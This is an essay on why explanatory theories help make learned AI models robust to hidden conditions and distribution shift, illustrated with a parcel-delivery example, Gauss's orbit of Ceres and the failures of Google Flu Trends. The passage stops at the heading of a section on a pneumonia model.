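# The value of explanatory theories for making AI systems robust

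## What an explanatory theory adds to a statistical model

Most artificial intelligence today uses machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples. The result is a statistical model, a rule fitted to data that predicts an outcome from inputs without stating what produces that outcome. Spam filters are statistical models, and so are neural networks, layered models that may contain billions of adjustable numbers. Scientists also predict with explanatory theories, which state what produces an outcome and let us derive when a pattern will hold and when it will not. A table of past tides is enough to forecast tomorrow's tide at the same harbour, but someone who knows that the Moon's gravity raises the tides can also work out what would happen if the Moon were closer.

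Critics of machine learning hold that a system without an explanatory theory is reliable only under the conditions in which its makers collected the data. Their opponents reply that, with enough data, prediction needs no theory. The dispute matters in practice because hospitals, banks and carmakers now use learned models, and unforeseen failures are the hardest to guard against.

### Red labels and a change of rota

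Suppose a delivery firm wants to predict which parcels will arrive on time. Its records contain only the colour of each parcel's label and whether the parcel arrived on time. In these records, 95% of the red-label parcels arrived on time, so a model fitted to them predicts 95% for the next one. The records omit who drove. Day drivers deliver 99% of their red-label parcels on time, and night drivers deliver 59% of theirs. Day drivers carried 90% of the red-label parcels in the records.

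Write x for what the model receives (a red label), y for the outcome (arrival on time) and c for the driver's shift. The ordinary rule for averaging over cases gives

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,c) P(c|x),

where the sum runs over the values of c. In words, the chance of y given x is the chance under each value of c, weighted by how often that value accompanies x. For the parcels:

0.99 × 0.90 + 0.59 × 0.10 = 0.891 + 0.059 = 0.95.

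The driver's shift is a hidden condition, meaning a circumstance, fixed or changing over time, on which a learned pattern depends but which the model does not represent. Now the firm changes its rota, and day drivers carry only 20% of the red-label parcels. Neither group of drivers has become better or worse, yet the true rate is

0.99 × 0.20 + 0.59 × 0.80 = 0.198 + 0.472 = 0.67.

The model still predicts 95%. Statisticians call a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on a distribution shift. A breakdown occurs when a hidden condition changes and a marked loss of accuracy or safety follows. When the condition has only two values, the error equals the gap between the two rates multiplied by the change in the share of cases with each value, here 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. A condition that has little effect or rarely changes can stay hidden for years without doing harm.

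A closer study of the old records could not have warned the firm if its day and night deliveries were mixed at random through the files. Suppose a second firm's drivers are all alike, each delivering 95% of red-label parcels on time. Both firms' records would show the same on-time rate, with the late parcels in no particular order. Yet the same change of rota would lower the first firm's rate by 28 percentage points and leave the second firm's unchanged. No analysis of labels and arrivals can tell the two firms apart, even with a million more rows of the same kind. New records will soon reveal the change, but only after parcels have arrived late.

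The firm had no reason to ask about drivers. A dispatcher who knows that night vans often find the reception desk closed can predict the fall in punctuality on the day the new rota goes up. The dispatcher can also use this explanation to decide which column to add to the records, after which an ordinary statistical model will learn the 99% and the 59% from the data. The explanation also supports a prediction that the two percentages alone do not. If customers install parcel lockers, the closed desk will stop mattering and the 59% will rise, so P(y|x,c), which stayed the same when the rota changed, will change too.

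A statistical pattern may not predict what happens when someone acts on it. An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x instead of just observing it. Suppose the depot gives red-label parcels mainly to day drivers. A red label is then good evidence that a parcel will be on time, but sticking one on a parcel that is already in a night van won't make it arrive sooner. The probability that a parcel is on time given that it has a red label, P(y|x), therefore differs from the probability that it is on time if someone puts a red label on it, P(y|do(x)). Observations alone have been proven insufficient, in general, to determine P(y|do(x)).

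### Conditions of place and conditions of time

Hidden conditions vary in two ways, and the remedies differ. A contextual condition is constant in the data but different elsewhere. For example, the firm opens a depot staffed only at night, and its red-label parcels arrive on time 59% of the time from the first day. A temporal condition changes over time, as the rota did. *Beyond generalization*, by the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), gives real examples of both. One model diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using hooks at the edges of the images, which may not indicate pneumonia at another hospital. Another model, which estimates the risk of loan default, treats social groups fairly at first but unfairly some months later, because better-off applicants have learned how to game it.

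Engineers can, in principle, test for a contextual condition before they deploy a model by gathering data at the new site. For a temporal condition, they can't gather future data, so they have to rely on either past records in which the condition happened to vary or an explanation of what might make it vary in future.

It also matters whether the change is visible in the inputs. Freiesleben and Grote cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists in development but could not grade many of the images in Thai clinics because the lighting was poor. Software can flag dim images because they look different from bright ones, but red labels look the same under either rota. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM, claims more broadly that a neural network cannot detect that it is in the wrong context and warn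 its user, which is correct for the parcels but too sweeping for the eye clinics.

Freiesleben and Grote define a target as robust to a modifier if the target stays stable, within a stated tolerance, under interventions on the modifier within a stated domain. For example, the target could be the accuracy of the 95% forecast and the modifier the share of day drivers. As that share ranges from 80% to 100%, the true rate ranges from 91% to 99%, so the forecast is robust over that domain with a tolerance of four points. This doesn't imply that it is robust outside the domain. Calling a model robust is therefore not very informative without naming a condition and a range.

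### The argument from induction

The philosophical case against relying on statistical models alone predates computers. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past observations do not logically guarantee future ones. The Sun has risen every day so far, but it does not follow that it will rise tomorrow. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, points out that astronomers predict our Sun will die billions of years from now, though no one has seen this happen. They cannot have based this prediction on the record of sunrises alone, because that record shows the Sun rising every day.

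The argument continues that a trained model is an induction of the kind Hume described. Its makers train it on examples until its error is acceptably small, then trust it with new cases on the assumption that the examples were representative. No sample contains every possible case, so the model may fail on a valid case that the sample left out. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that failure is possible. The likelihood and size of a failure depend on the quantities in the parcel formula, which Hume's argument does not address.

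The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists make bold conjectures, try to refute them and keep those that survive, rather than obtaining theories by generalising from data. A conjecture can concern things that nobody has yet recorded, so it is not limited to the sample. But many poor conjectures can also be tested. If testability were all that counted, a myth that makes testable predictions about the gods would qualify as science.

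In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stricter criterion that a good explanation accounts for what we observe while being hard to vary. He contrasts two explanations of the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves at regular intervals. One could replace Demeter with another deity, or grief with anger, and the myth would fit the facts just as well. Had the facts been different, one could have changed the myth to fit those too. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. Apart from a few quantities such as the angle of tilt, this explanation is geometry, which nobody can alter to suit an awkward observation. Deutsch calls the benefit "reach", meaning that the theory also applies beyond the observations it was meant to explain. A person who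 had never left Athens could have used the tilt theory, which accounts for the Sun's changing height in the sky, to derive that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons and that the summer Sun shines at midnight near the poles.

*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) argues that theories can extrapolate where learned models fail. When engineers say that a model generalises, they usually mean that it does well on new data from the same source as its training data. Elton reserves "extrapolation" for prediction under conditions outside the range of that data. Einstein predicted in 1915 that light passing near the Sun would bend, before anyone had observed it. By contrast, a model that Elton and colleagues had trained on explosives and propellants predicted a high explosive energy for a sugar molecule.

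Elton concedes that nobody has turned "hard to vary" into a formal measure, and sketches two possible measures. Internal variability is how much one can change a model without changing its predictions. External variability is how much one must change it to fit new data. Ideally, this would be the length of the shortest program that turns the old model into one that fits, but no algorithm can compute that length in general. The criterion therefore remains a matter of judgement. A commenter on the essay *The Worldview of David Deutsch* objects that it is only a subjective form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and does not explain why simple explanations should be true. According to Elton, Deutsch answers this charge by noting that the explanation "Demeter did it" is very simple but can be varied at will. This shows that the two ideas differ, but not why an explanation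 that is hard to vary should be true.

Good performance on familiar data is not, by itself, evidence about performance in unfamiliar conditions. Elton and Habaraduwa draw a broader conclusion than their evidence supports. Elton wrote that deep learning would never be capable of certain forms of extrapolation, and Habaraduwa likewise holds that inductive methods cannot achieve it. Their evidence was the failures of the systems of the day, such as a game-playing program whose performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher on the screen. Such failures prove that a network can miss a condition, but not that every network must, and so general a limit is hard to defend now that AI systems prove open mathematical conjectures.

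### Bird weights and powered flight

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) object to the principle that one should believe a thing only in proportion to the existing evidence for it. In their view, new knowledge often begins with a belief that goes beyond the data or even contradicts them, which they call a data-belief asymmetry. Such a belief leads its holder to act and produce new data.

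The invention of the aeroplane shows what an explanatory theory can add to a statistical pattern. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte compared birds that fly with birds that do not, found no flier above 50 pounds, and concluded that a machine carrying a human being could never leave the ground. The pattern was real, but it covered only birds. The Wright brothers instead asked what keeps a bird in the air, and divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they tested wings of different shapes, sizes and angles in a wind tunnel they had built, and found that the figures of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had overstated it. These tests were interventions, because the brothers chose the design of each wing and measured the effect, and they covered combinations that no data on birds contained.

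The Wright brothers' case is a persuasive illustration of what a causal question is good for, but much weaker evidence about people and machines in general. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the case opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or just ahead of its time. Not every sceptic relied only on correlations, either. Lord Kelvin, whose work on fluids and gases bore directly on flight, declared that he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in it. He had most of the relevant theory and still drew the wrong conclusion, while the Wrights had a more precise question and a way to measure the answer.

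### How Gauss found Ceres

On 1 January 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi noticed a faint object moving against the stars. He followed it for 41 days before it disappeared into the glare of the Sun. The object was Ceres, the largest body between Mars and Jupiter, and nobody knew where to look for it when it became visible again. Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated its orbit that autumn. Habaraduwa treats the calculation as an early example of what machine learning does now. In this account, Gauss fitted six numbers to Piazzi's observations using least squares, which picks the values that make the sum of the squared errors smallest, and so obtained a prediction without an explanation.

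*Giuseppe Piazzi and the Discovery of Ceres*, by Foderà Serio, Manara and Sicoli, reproduces the positions that Piazzi sent to colleagues. The right ascension of Ceres, the celestial counterpart of longitude, was 51°47′ on 1 January and 51°46′ on 23 January. In between, Ceres had drifted backwards, stopped, and reversed direction on about 11 January. A straight line through the two positions would keep Ceres at practically the same right ascension for ever. More flexible curves could follow the turn, but many different curves fit the same few points and then diverge. The turn occurred largely because Piazzi was observing from an Earth that was itself moving round the Sun, and a table of angles does not record that motion.

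Gauss could allow for it because he assumed that Ceres moved on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, as Johannes Kepler had found for the planets. ThatsMaths' *Gauss Predicts the Orbit of Ceres* (2021) explains why three sightings are then enough. Six numbers fix such an orbit: two for the tilt of its plane, three for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and one for the planet's place along it. A sighting from Earth gives two angles but no distance, so three sightings give six angles for the six unknowns. Gauss first estimated the distance to Ceres at the middle sighting, used that to calculate the other two distances and a rough orbit, and repeated the process until the results agreed. According to MacTutor's *The Missing Planet*, he used only three of Piazzi's observations, and least squares grew out of this work later. ThatsMaths says he combined several such triplets, but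 also that it is doubtful he applied least squares to Ceres.

Gauss recalled in *Theory of the Motion of the Heavenly Bodies Moving about the Sun* (1809) that the observations of Ceres covered an arc of only three degrees, and that the planet had to be sought in a very remote part of the sky. The astronomer Franz Xaver von Zach observed it on 7 December with the help of Gauss's figures and confirmed it on the last night of the year. The fit extrapolated because Kepler's laws had fixed its form in advance. Habaraduwa mentions that the six-element equation came from Kepler, but then contrasts Gauss's six parameters with the billions in a neural network, as though the count were what mattered. The origin of the equation matters more, so Ceres supports the case for theory more strongly than he suggests.

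Kepler's theory of elliptical orbits also needed a good method of calculation. By June, Johann Karl Burckhardt in Paris had fitted both a circle and an ellipse to Piazzi's sightings, but Foderà Serio and colleagues report that even the ellipse was too inaccurate to guide a search. Gauss used the same theory with a better method.

The Titius-Bode law takes the series 4, 4+3, 4+6, 4+12 and so on, divides each term by ten, and gives roughly the planets' distances from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1. It put the next planet beyond Saturn at 19.6, and Uranus, discovered in 1781, is at 19.2. It also put a planet at 2.8, where none was known, and Ceres was later found at 2.77. These were impressive predictions, but the term after 19.6 is 38.8, and Neptune, found in 1846, is at about 30. Because astronomers could not explain why the distances followed the pattern, they could not work out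 where it would stop holding.

### The case for prediction without theory

Anderson (2008), the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, took the opposing view in *The End of Theory*. He argued that enormous data sets were making the cycle of hypothesis, model and test obsolete, and wrote that "Correlation is enough." He pointed out that Google ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links without knowing why one page was better than another, and matched advertisements to pages without any theory of either. In biology he cited Craig Venter, who discovered thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other life-forms by sequencing genetic material from the sea and the air, but could say almost nothing else about them. *The End of Theory?* (2008), subtitled "Not Likely", was a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that rejected Anderson's argument within days.

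Anderson's commercial examples are real successes, and they all come from settings where a company can safely learn of a change from its own errors. A search engine constantly receives new links and clicks, the company can refit it immediately, and one poor ranking does little harm. His biological example depends on more theory than he allowed. To infer a new species from an unfamiliar sequence, a biologist must already assume that organisms inherit their genes and that different species carry different sequences.

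Seven years before Anderson, the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman made a more careful case in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which described two cultures among statisticians. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed an equation for how the data arose, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and then drew conclusions from the fitted weights. The other 2% treated the process as unknown and judged a model by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. Breiman sided with the minority. He warned that conclusions drawn from an assumed equation are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and that several equations may fit the same data equally well while giving different accounts of how the data arose.

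The warning is sound, but it does not apply to explanatory theories as such. A weighted sum that an analyst adopts out of habit is still a statistical model, however much it resembles a law. Breiman's own best example also used some chemistry. To detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra (records of how a molecule breaks into fragments), his team researched the marks that chlorine leaves and built them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The resulting decision tree was about 95% accurate. The team had randomly divided 30,000 compounds into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, which is a fair test of how the tree would perform on more compounds of the same sort. But a random split cannot reveal a condition that is the same in both parts, which is why holding back a fifth of the parcel records would have confirmed the 95% figure in that example.

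In a comment printed with Breiman's article, the British statistician D. R. Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical black box can be the better choice when new cases closely resemble the data. He suggested short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as examples. But often, he wrote, "the prediction is under quite different conditions from the data", as when predicting how an epidemic of a new brain disease will develop, or what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used a tenth fewer X-rays. Without some understanding of the underlying process, answers become more tentative the further a question moves from the available data. Cox's distinction seems right, but it is hard to apply when people misjudge how closely new cases resemble the data, as the delivery firm did when it believed that its new parcels were just like its old ones.

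### Theories have hidden conditions too

A defender of statistical models can reply that theories also depend on unstated circumstances. Gauss's preface gives two examples. Astronomers before him computed the paths of comets as parabolas, although Gauss thought it highly improbable that any comet followed one exactly. The assumption worked because comets were visible only near the Sun, where a parabola is almost indistinguishable from a very long ellipse. When Uranus was discovered, astronomers tried a circular orbit, which worked by what Gauss called a "happy accident", since the planet's actual orbit is nearly circular. In both cases, people with an excellent theory relied on a condition they had not checked and were lucky that it held.

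Explanatory theories and statistical models differ only in degree, but the step from Kepler to Newton shows that the difference matters. Kepler found his ellipses in observations of five planets, so his laws, taken alone, were a regularity with no stated limits. Newton derived the same orbits from gravitation, on the condition that the Sun's attraction controls the body's motion. His derivation also implies that a faster body may follow a parabola or a hyperbola, which extended the theory to comets, and that a planet will leave its ellipse if another mass pulls on it strongly enough. Newton's theory has limits too, but unlike Kepler's laws alone, it gives astronomers specific things to check before they expect an ellipse, such as the body's speed and the pull of other masses.

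Statistical models are never quite free of theory. Felin and Holweg remark in a footnote that "theory-free" learning is full of small theories, which enter when engineers choose the data, the network design and the measure of error. These choices give a learning method its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it selects when the data fit several. Gauss's ellipse was an extreme inductive bias because it excluded every path outside one family of curves. A modern network excludes far less and relies on data to narrow down the remaining possibilities. For any particular failure or success, it is therefore useful to ask which condition mattered and whether a theory or more data revealed it.

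### Theories of the domain and theories of the network

An explanatory theory can help with an AI system in two ways. A domain theory explains what the system predicts, such as gravity, the spread of a disease or a delivery driver's working day. We can use it to derive which changes in the world will disrupt a pattern the system has learned. A theory of the network explains how a neural network learns and behaves, whatever its subject. The hidden conditions in this theory are part of the training process: how large a step the network takes at each correction, how big the network is, and which of the many rules that fit the data it ends up learning.

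Suppose the firm replaces its simple model with a neural network and then introduces an orange label. The manager needs to understand deliveries to work out whether orange parcels will be late, but that knowledge isn't enough to predict the network's output for a colour that wasn't in its training data. The network might treat orange as a kind of red or produce an arbitrary number with great confidence, and predicting which requires an understanding of neural networks.

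## Google Flu Trends: predictions that failed when search behaviour changed

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, a service that estimated how much influenza there was in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. Earlier that year Anderson had cited Google's search and advertising businesses as proof that correlation is enough, and Flu Trends applied the same approach to public health. The official figures came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects doctors' reports on the share of their visits that are for influenza-like illness. Those reports take one to two weeks to appear, whereas Google can count searches at once. A reliable way to estimate doctor visits from searches would have given health officials that much extra warning.

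### From search terms to doctor visits

Google's engineers started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries. They compared each query separately with the CDC's past figures, kept the 45 that matched best, and added them together. Write Q for the share of all searches that these queries made up in a given week, and I for the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe the model as a straight line on the log-odds scale:

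ln(I / (1 − I)) = a + b ln(Q / (1 − Q)).

The engineers fitted the two numbers a and b to past seasons. When shares are small, p / (1 − p) is nearly equal to p, so if b is close to 1, doubling the share of flu-related searches roughly doubles the estimated share of flu visits. The formula does not represent why people search. If healthy people begin to search for flu, or ill people switch to other words, Q changes while I does not, and the estimate is wrong by roughly the same proportion. The estimates therefore depend on an unstated assumption that the number of searches per flu visit stays the same as in those past seasons.

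The engineers' method of choosing queries added another weakness. They had 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points to match. If one query in 100,000 had matched by chance, there would have been 500 such queries for the model's 45 places. The engineers found some, such as searches about high-school basketball, whose season is also in winter, and removed them by hand because they knew basketball has nothing to do with flu. A query with a less obvious link to winter would have stayed in.

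To check for overfitting, the engineers held back one flu season, and the model did about as well on it as on the others. But all five years of data contained only ordinary winter epidemics, so this test, like holding back a fifth of the parcel records, couldn't show how the model would do in conditions missing from the data. The queries that passed were only loosely about flu. According to Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, 42% of the model's search volume concerned complications such as pneumonia, 28% concerned antibiotics or related diseases such as strep throat, and 8% concerned the symptoms of flu itself.

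### The missed first wave of 2009

In the spring of 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1 ("swine flu"), spread from Mexico to the United States. Over the previous five and a half years, the correlation between Flu Trends' estimates and the CDC's figures had been 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two always moved in proportion. From the end of March to the beginning of August it was 0.29. In the second wave, from August to December, the correlation recovered to 0.92, but it did not reveal that the estimates were far too low. Their typical error was 2.3 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.6 before the pandemic.

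Cook and colleagues traced part of the failure by rebuilding the estimate from single queries. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the CDC's figures closely, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below them. The model depended heavily on searches about complications, which people were making less often. The reasons are less certain than these measurements. People may use different words when they catch flu in summer, and in the first weeks they may have gone to the doctor more readily with mild illness, which would have raised the official figure itself.

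Commentators had warned that Flu Trends would work only as long as people kept searching for health information in the same way. Thinking about why people search was enough to identify this condition, but not to predict when search behaviour would change or by how much. No one could have found the condition from the data beforehand, because the data included no unusual outbreak.

Google released a revised model on 24 September 2009, seven weeks after the first wave ended. It used about 160 queries, and searches about symptoms made up more than two thirds of their volume. Fitting the model to a few months of new data restored its accuracy. Its correlation with the first wave was 0.95, but this is weak evidence because the engineers had included that wave in the data they fitted. The second wave is a better test because most of it came after the fitting period. For that wave, the correlation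 was 0.99 and the typical error was 0.7 points.

### Two years of overestimates

Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its models every year, but the 2009 version was still running, essentially unchanged, four years later. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. They overshot the 2011–12 season by more than 50% and reached more than double the CDC's figure the following winter. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Flu Trends placed the 2012–13 peak three weeks late, when the official count for the true peak week was already out.

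The most common explanation for the errors was news coverage, since healthy people who read about a bad flu season may search for it. News can disturb the figures for a short time, and Cook and colleagues left two weeks of spring 2009 out of their scores because media attention was so intense. But a scare in one winter cannot account for two years of errors. Critics also pointed out that the 2009 version had coped with the alarms over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009, though Google had fitted that version to data from both periods, which weakens this argument.

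Google's changes to its own search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Both changes could have prompted flu-related searches that people would not otherwise have made. The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu rose and fell with the model's errors. The evidence is still circumstantial. Google never published a full list of the model's queries, so outsiders could not check whether the model used the affected searches, and the company reported 86 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone. A proper test would have required Google to intervene, by withholding the suggestions from a random group of users and comparing their searches with everyone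 else's.

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the service probably doesn't deserve its reputation as a lesson in the hubris of big data, because the best-known analysis of its errors followed an anomalous season. That season inflated the average error, but it doesn't explain why the estimates were too high in nearly every week of the two years.

### Haavelmo's throttle and the Lucas critique

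Economists had described this kind of failure long before search engines existed. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Trygve Haavelmo imagined testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each throttle position. The resulting table may be very accurate, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed on that road. But it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may stop being accurate as soon as part of the engine changes. Someone who understands the engine can work out how a worn part or a steep hill will affect the speed. Haavelmo called a relation more "autonomous" the wider the range of changes under which it still holds, and the relation between throttle and speed has little autonomy.

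In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in people's behaviour may change because someone acts on it. In past data, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might hope to create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But firms may have been hiring because they mistook a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods. If so, once the government raises inflation on purpose, firms and workers come to expect it and build it into prices and wages. The extra hiring then stops, and the policy has ended a pattern that was real in the past data. Lucas concluded that economists should predict a policy's effects from things the policy does not change, such as people's preferences.

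Flu Trends is closer to Haavelmo's car, because a redesign of the search page could change what people typed even if they didn't know Flu Trends existed. The loan applicants who learned to game a credit model are closer to Lucas's case. After a redesign, engineers can refit the model once and it will be right until the next redesign, but if people respond to the model itself, each refit may provoke a new response.

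### Refitting every week

A model that engineers refit constantly might have avoided the second failure. In 2015 the statisticians Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data". It estimates the current week's flu activity as

y(t) = m + Σ αⱼ y(t − j) + Σ βᵢ xᵢ(t),

where the first sum runs over the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks and the second over the current volumes of 100 search terms. Every week the procedure fits all the weights again to the latest two years of data. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, so a search term that stops following flu soon loses its influence. ARGO was more accurate than every version of Flu Trends, although it used cruder search data that anyone could download.

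Much of the gain comes from using recent official figures. During the long period of overestimates, a model based only on the CDC's delayed reports and the time of year had an average error 36% smaller than that of Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data were a better guide to the current week than Flu Trends. Combining the delayed reports with Flu Trends and its recent errors made the average error 52% smaller than that of Flu Trends alone and a quarter smaller than that of the delayed reports alone. The searches still contained useful information, and Google could have extracted it without knowing why the estimates had drifted, because one week's error helped to predict the next.

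The recency rule in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) uses a single number. It predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the most recent one, and it was more accurate than Flu Trends. In Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a chart from March 2007 to the end of the series in August 2015 shows the rule's predictions almost matching the observed values, but any slow-moving series would look almost identical to a copy of itself shifted by a week on a chart covering eight years. Because the rule always predicts no change, it is late whenever the trend reverses.

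Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit the success partly to simplicity. *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* replies that simplicity should not be confused with adaptability, and Flu Trends supports this point. Once the queries had been chosen, its formula was very simple, with one input and two fitted numbers, but it failed because those numbers stayed the same while search behaviour changed. ARGO is much more complex, with more than 150 weights, yet it adapts well.

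Forecasters have also found signals more directly related to illness than searches are. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, tried adding search data, wastewater measurements and emergency department visits to its models, and the emergency visits improved the scores most. Far fewer people go to an emergency department because of a headline than might search because of one.

### What equations of transmission add

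A domain theory of influenza starts from how the disease spreads. In the simplest version, let s be the share of the population that can still catch the virus and i the share that is infectious. Then

ds/dt = −βsi and di/dt = βsi − γi.

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the fraction of infectious people who recover each day. Infections rise as long as βs is greater than γ. Each new infection leaves fewer people susceptible, so the equations imply that an epidemic will peak and decline, even when the data so far show only growth.

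They also explain how flu can spread in summer. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.25 and β is 0.50 in winter and 0.35 in summer. If 60% of people are susceptible to an ordinary strain, βs is 0.30 in winter and 0.21 in summer, so the strain spreads in winter and fades in summer. Almost everyone is susceptible to a new strain, so βs is about 0.35 even in summer, and the strain spreads. A statistical model fitted to five ordinary winters cannot learn this, because immunity varied too little in its data.

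The theory also has a hidden condition, because β depends on how often people meet, which changes with how they react to the epidemic. *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* followed one transmission model of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom from 2020 to 2024. In the first year, the model's predictions were within 5% at three, six and twelve months. By the third year, they were reasonable at three months but not at six or twelve, possibly because of the Omicron variants and changes in people's behaviour. Accuracy appeared to return in the final year, with twelve-month errors below 30%, but those predictions were for cumulative totals, which already included several years of past cases.

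### Transmission models in the forecasting hubs

Since 2013 the CDC has run FluSight, in which teams submit flu forecasts before the outcomes are known. In recent seasons, teams have forecast hospital admissions, giving ranges at several levels of confidence. The forecasts are scored with a penalty called the weighted interval score, which grows when the ranges are wide or the outcome falls outside them. A model's relative score is its penalty divided by that of a baseline that forecasts no change, which is essentially the recency rule with a margin of error. A model with a relative score below 1 did better than the baseline. The table below gives relative scores, averaged over forecasts one to four weeks ahead, from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024).

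| Model | Type | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | statistical | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PSI-DICE | transmission | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | transmission | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| JHU-CovidSP | transmission | – | 1.88 |
| FluSight ensemble | combination of submitted models | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| No-change baseline | recency rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best transmission model scored 12% worse than the best statistical model in the first season and 9% better in the second. Both seasons were unusual, since the first had a second wave that lasted into June and the second began very early, so these results don't clearly show that theory helps in unusual seasons. The gap between the best and worst transmission models is also much larger than the gap between the two types. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar spread in forecasts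 for Italy, where one transmission model came first with a relative score of 0.54 and another scored 1.64.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the longest record, which covers ten seasons. Statistical models generally predicted doctor visits better than transmission models did, but neither type was consistently more accurate after the target changed to hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, so a team's experience may matter more than its type of model. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* compared 181,851 predictions of COVID-19 in Europe from 47 models and found little systematic difference between model types after adjusting for how hard each situation was to predict.

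Transmission models did not consistently outperform other models even when a transmission simulator had generated the epidemics. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* tested 14 models on such outbreaks, one and two weeks ahead, and each was the best at some point and the worst at another. One possible reason is that the susceptible share s barely changes early in an outbreak, so di/dt is close to a constant times the infected share i. This gives exponential growth, which a statistical model can fit from recent counts alone. The theory improves the forecast only once the fall in s begins to affect growth, and forecasters have to estimate s from the same noisy counts.

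Theory has more potential to improve forecasts over longer horizons. In *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, a study of Hong Kong, transmission models outperformed a standard statistical model at one to four weeks and at up to three months. After the researchers let humidity and temperature affect transmission, the models also outperformed it at 14 to 26 weeks. Adding these climate terms improved the transmission model's interval score by 15%. This evidence is far weaker than the FluSight record because it comes from one city and a comparison with one statistical model, but FluSight's scores for hospital admissions stop at four weeks.

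Combining the two approaches can work better than using either alone. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used a language model to write and rewrite programs for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. For each forecasting period, the system chose a program based on how well that program had performed over the preceding six weeks, so it could replace the whole model instead of just adjusting the weights. On past data from the 2024–25 season, the system had an average penalty of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's combined forecast. One successful hybrid joined a model of disease spread to a statistical model of recent trends. But the components that appeared most often in the successful hybrids were the statistical model and a record of historical averages, neither of which contains any theory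 of transmission.

### The delay in every repair

Refitting a model works when conditions change slowly compared with the time it takes to collect new outcomes. The drift from 2011 to 2013 was slow enough, because the errors persisted for two years while the CDC published the correct figures every week. Refitting the model on those figures would have removed most of the errors within a season, even if nobody had identified the cause.

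Sudden changes are harder. If a model gives equal weight to each of the last 104 weeks, then ten weeks after a change less than a tenth of its data reflect the new conditions. A shorter window reacts faster but leaves less data to average out the noise, and the recency rule, with a window of one week, still misses every turning point. Flu can change faster than any of these repairs can adjust. In the autumn of 2022, weekly admissions in the United States rose from about 1,000 to 26,600 in a little over two months. In the worst week for forecasts four weeks ahead, the FluSight ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome only 15% of the time, according to Mathis and colleagues. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that in the following season the ensemble's 50% range missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. The no-change baseline beat nine of the 28 models that season.

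An explanation of the pattern could have shortened the delay in 2009. Someone who thought particular worries prompted flu searches would have had a reason to track searches for symptoms separately from searches for complications. Estimates from the two groups began to diverge during the pandemic, and Google could have seen this in its own search data before the CDC's reports arrived. The divergence would have given the engineers a reason to distrust the total while the outbreak was still under way, instead of in September, though it would not have shown which estimate was right.

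## A pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

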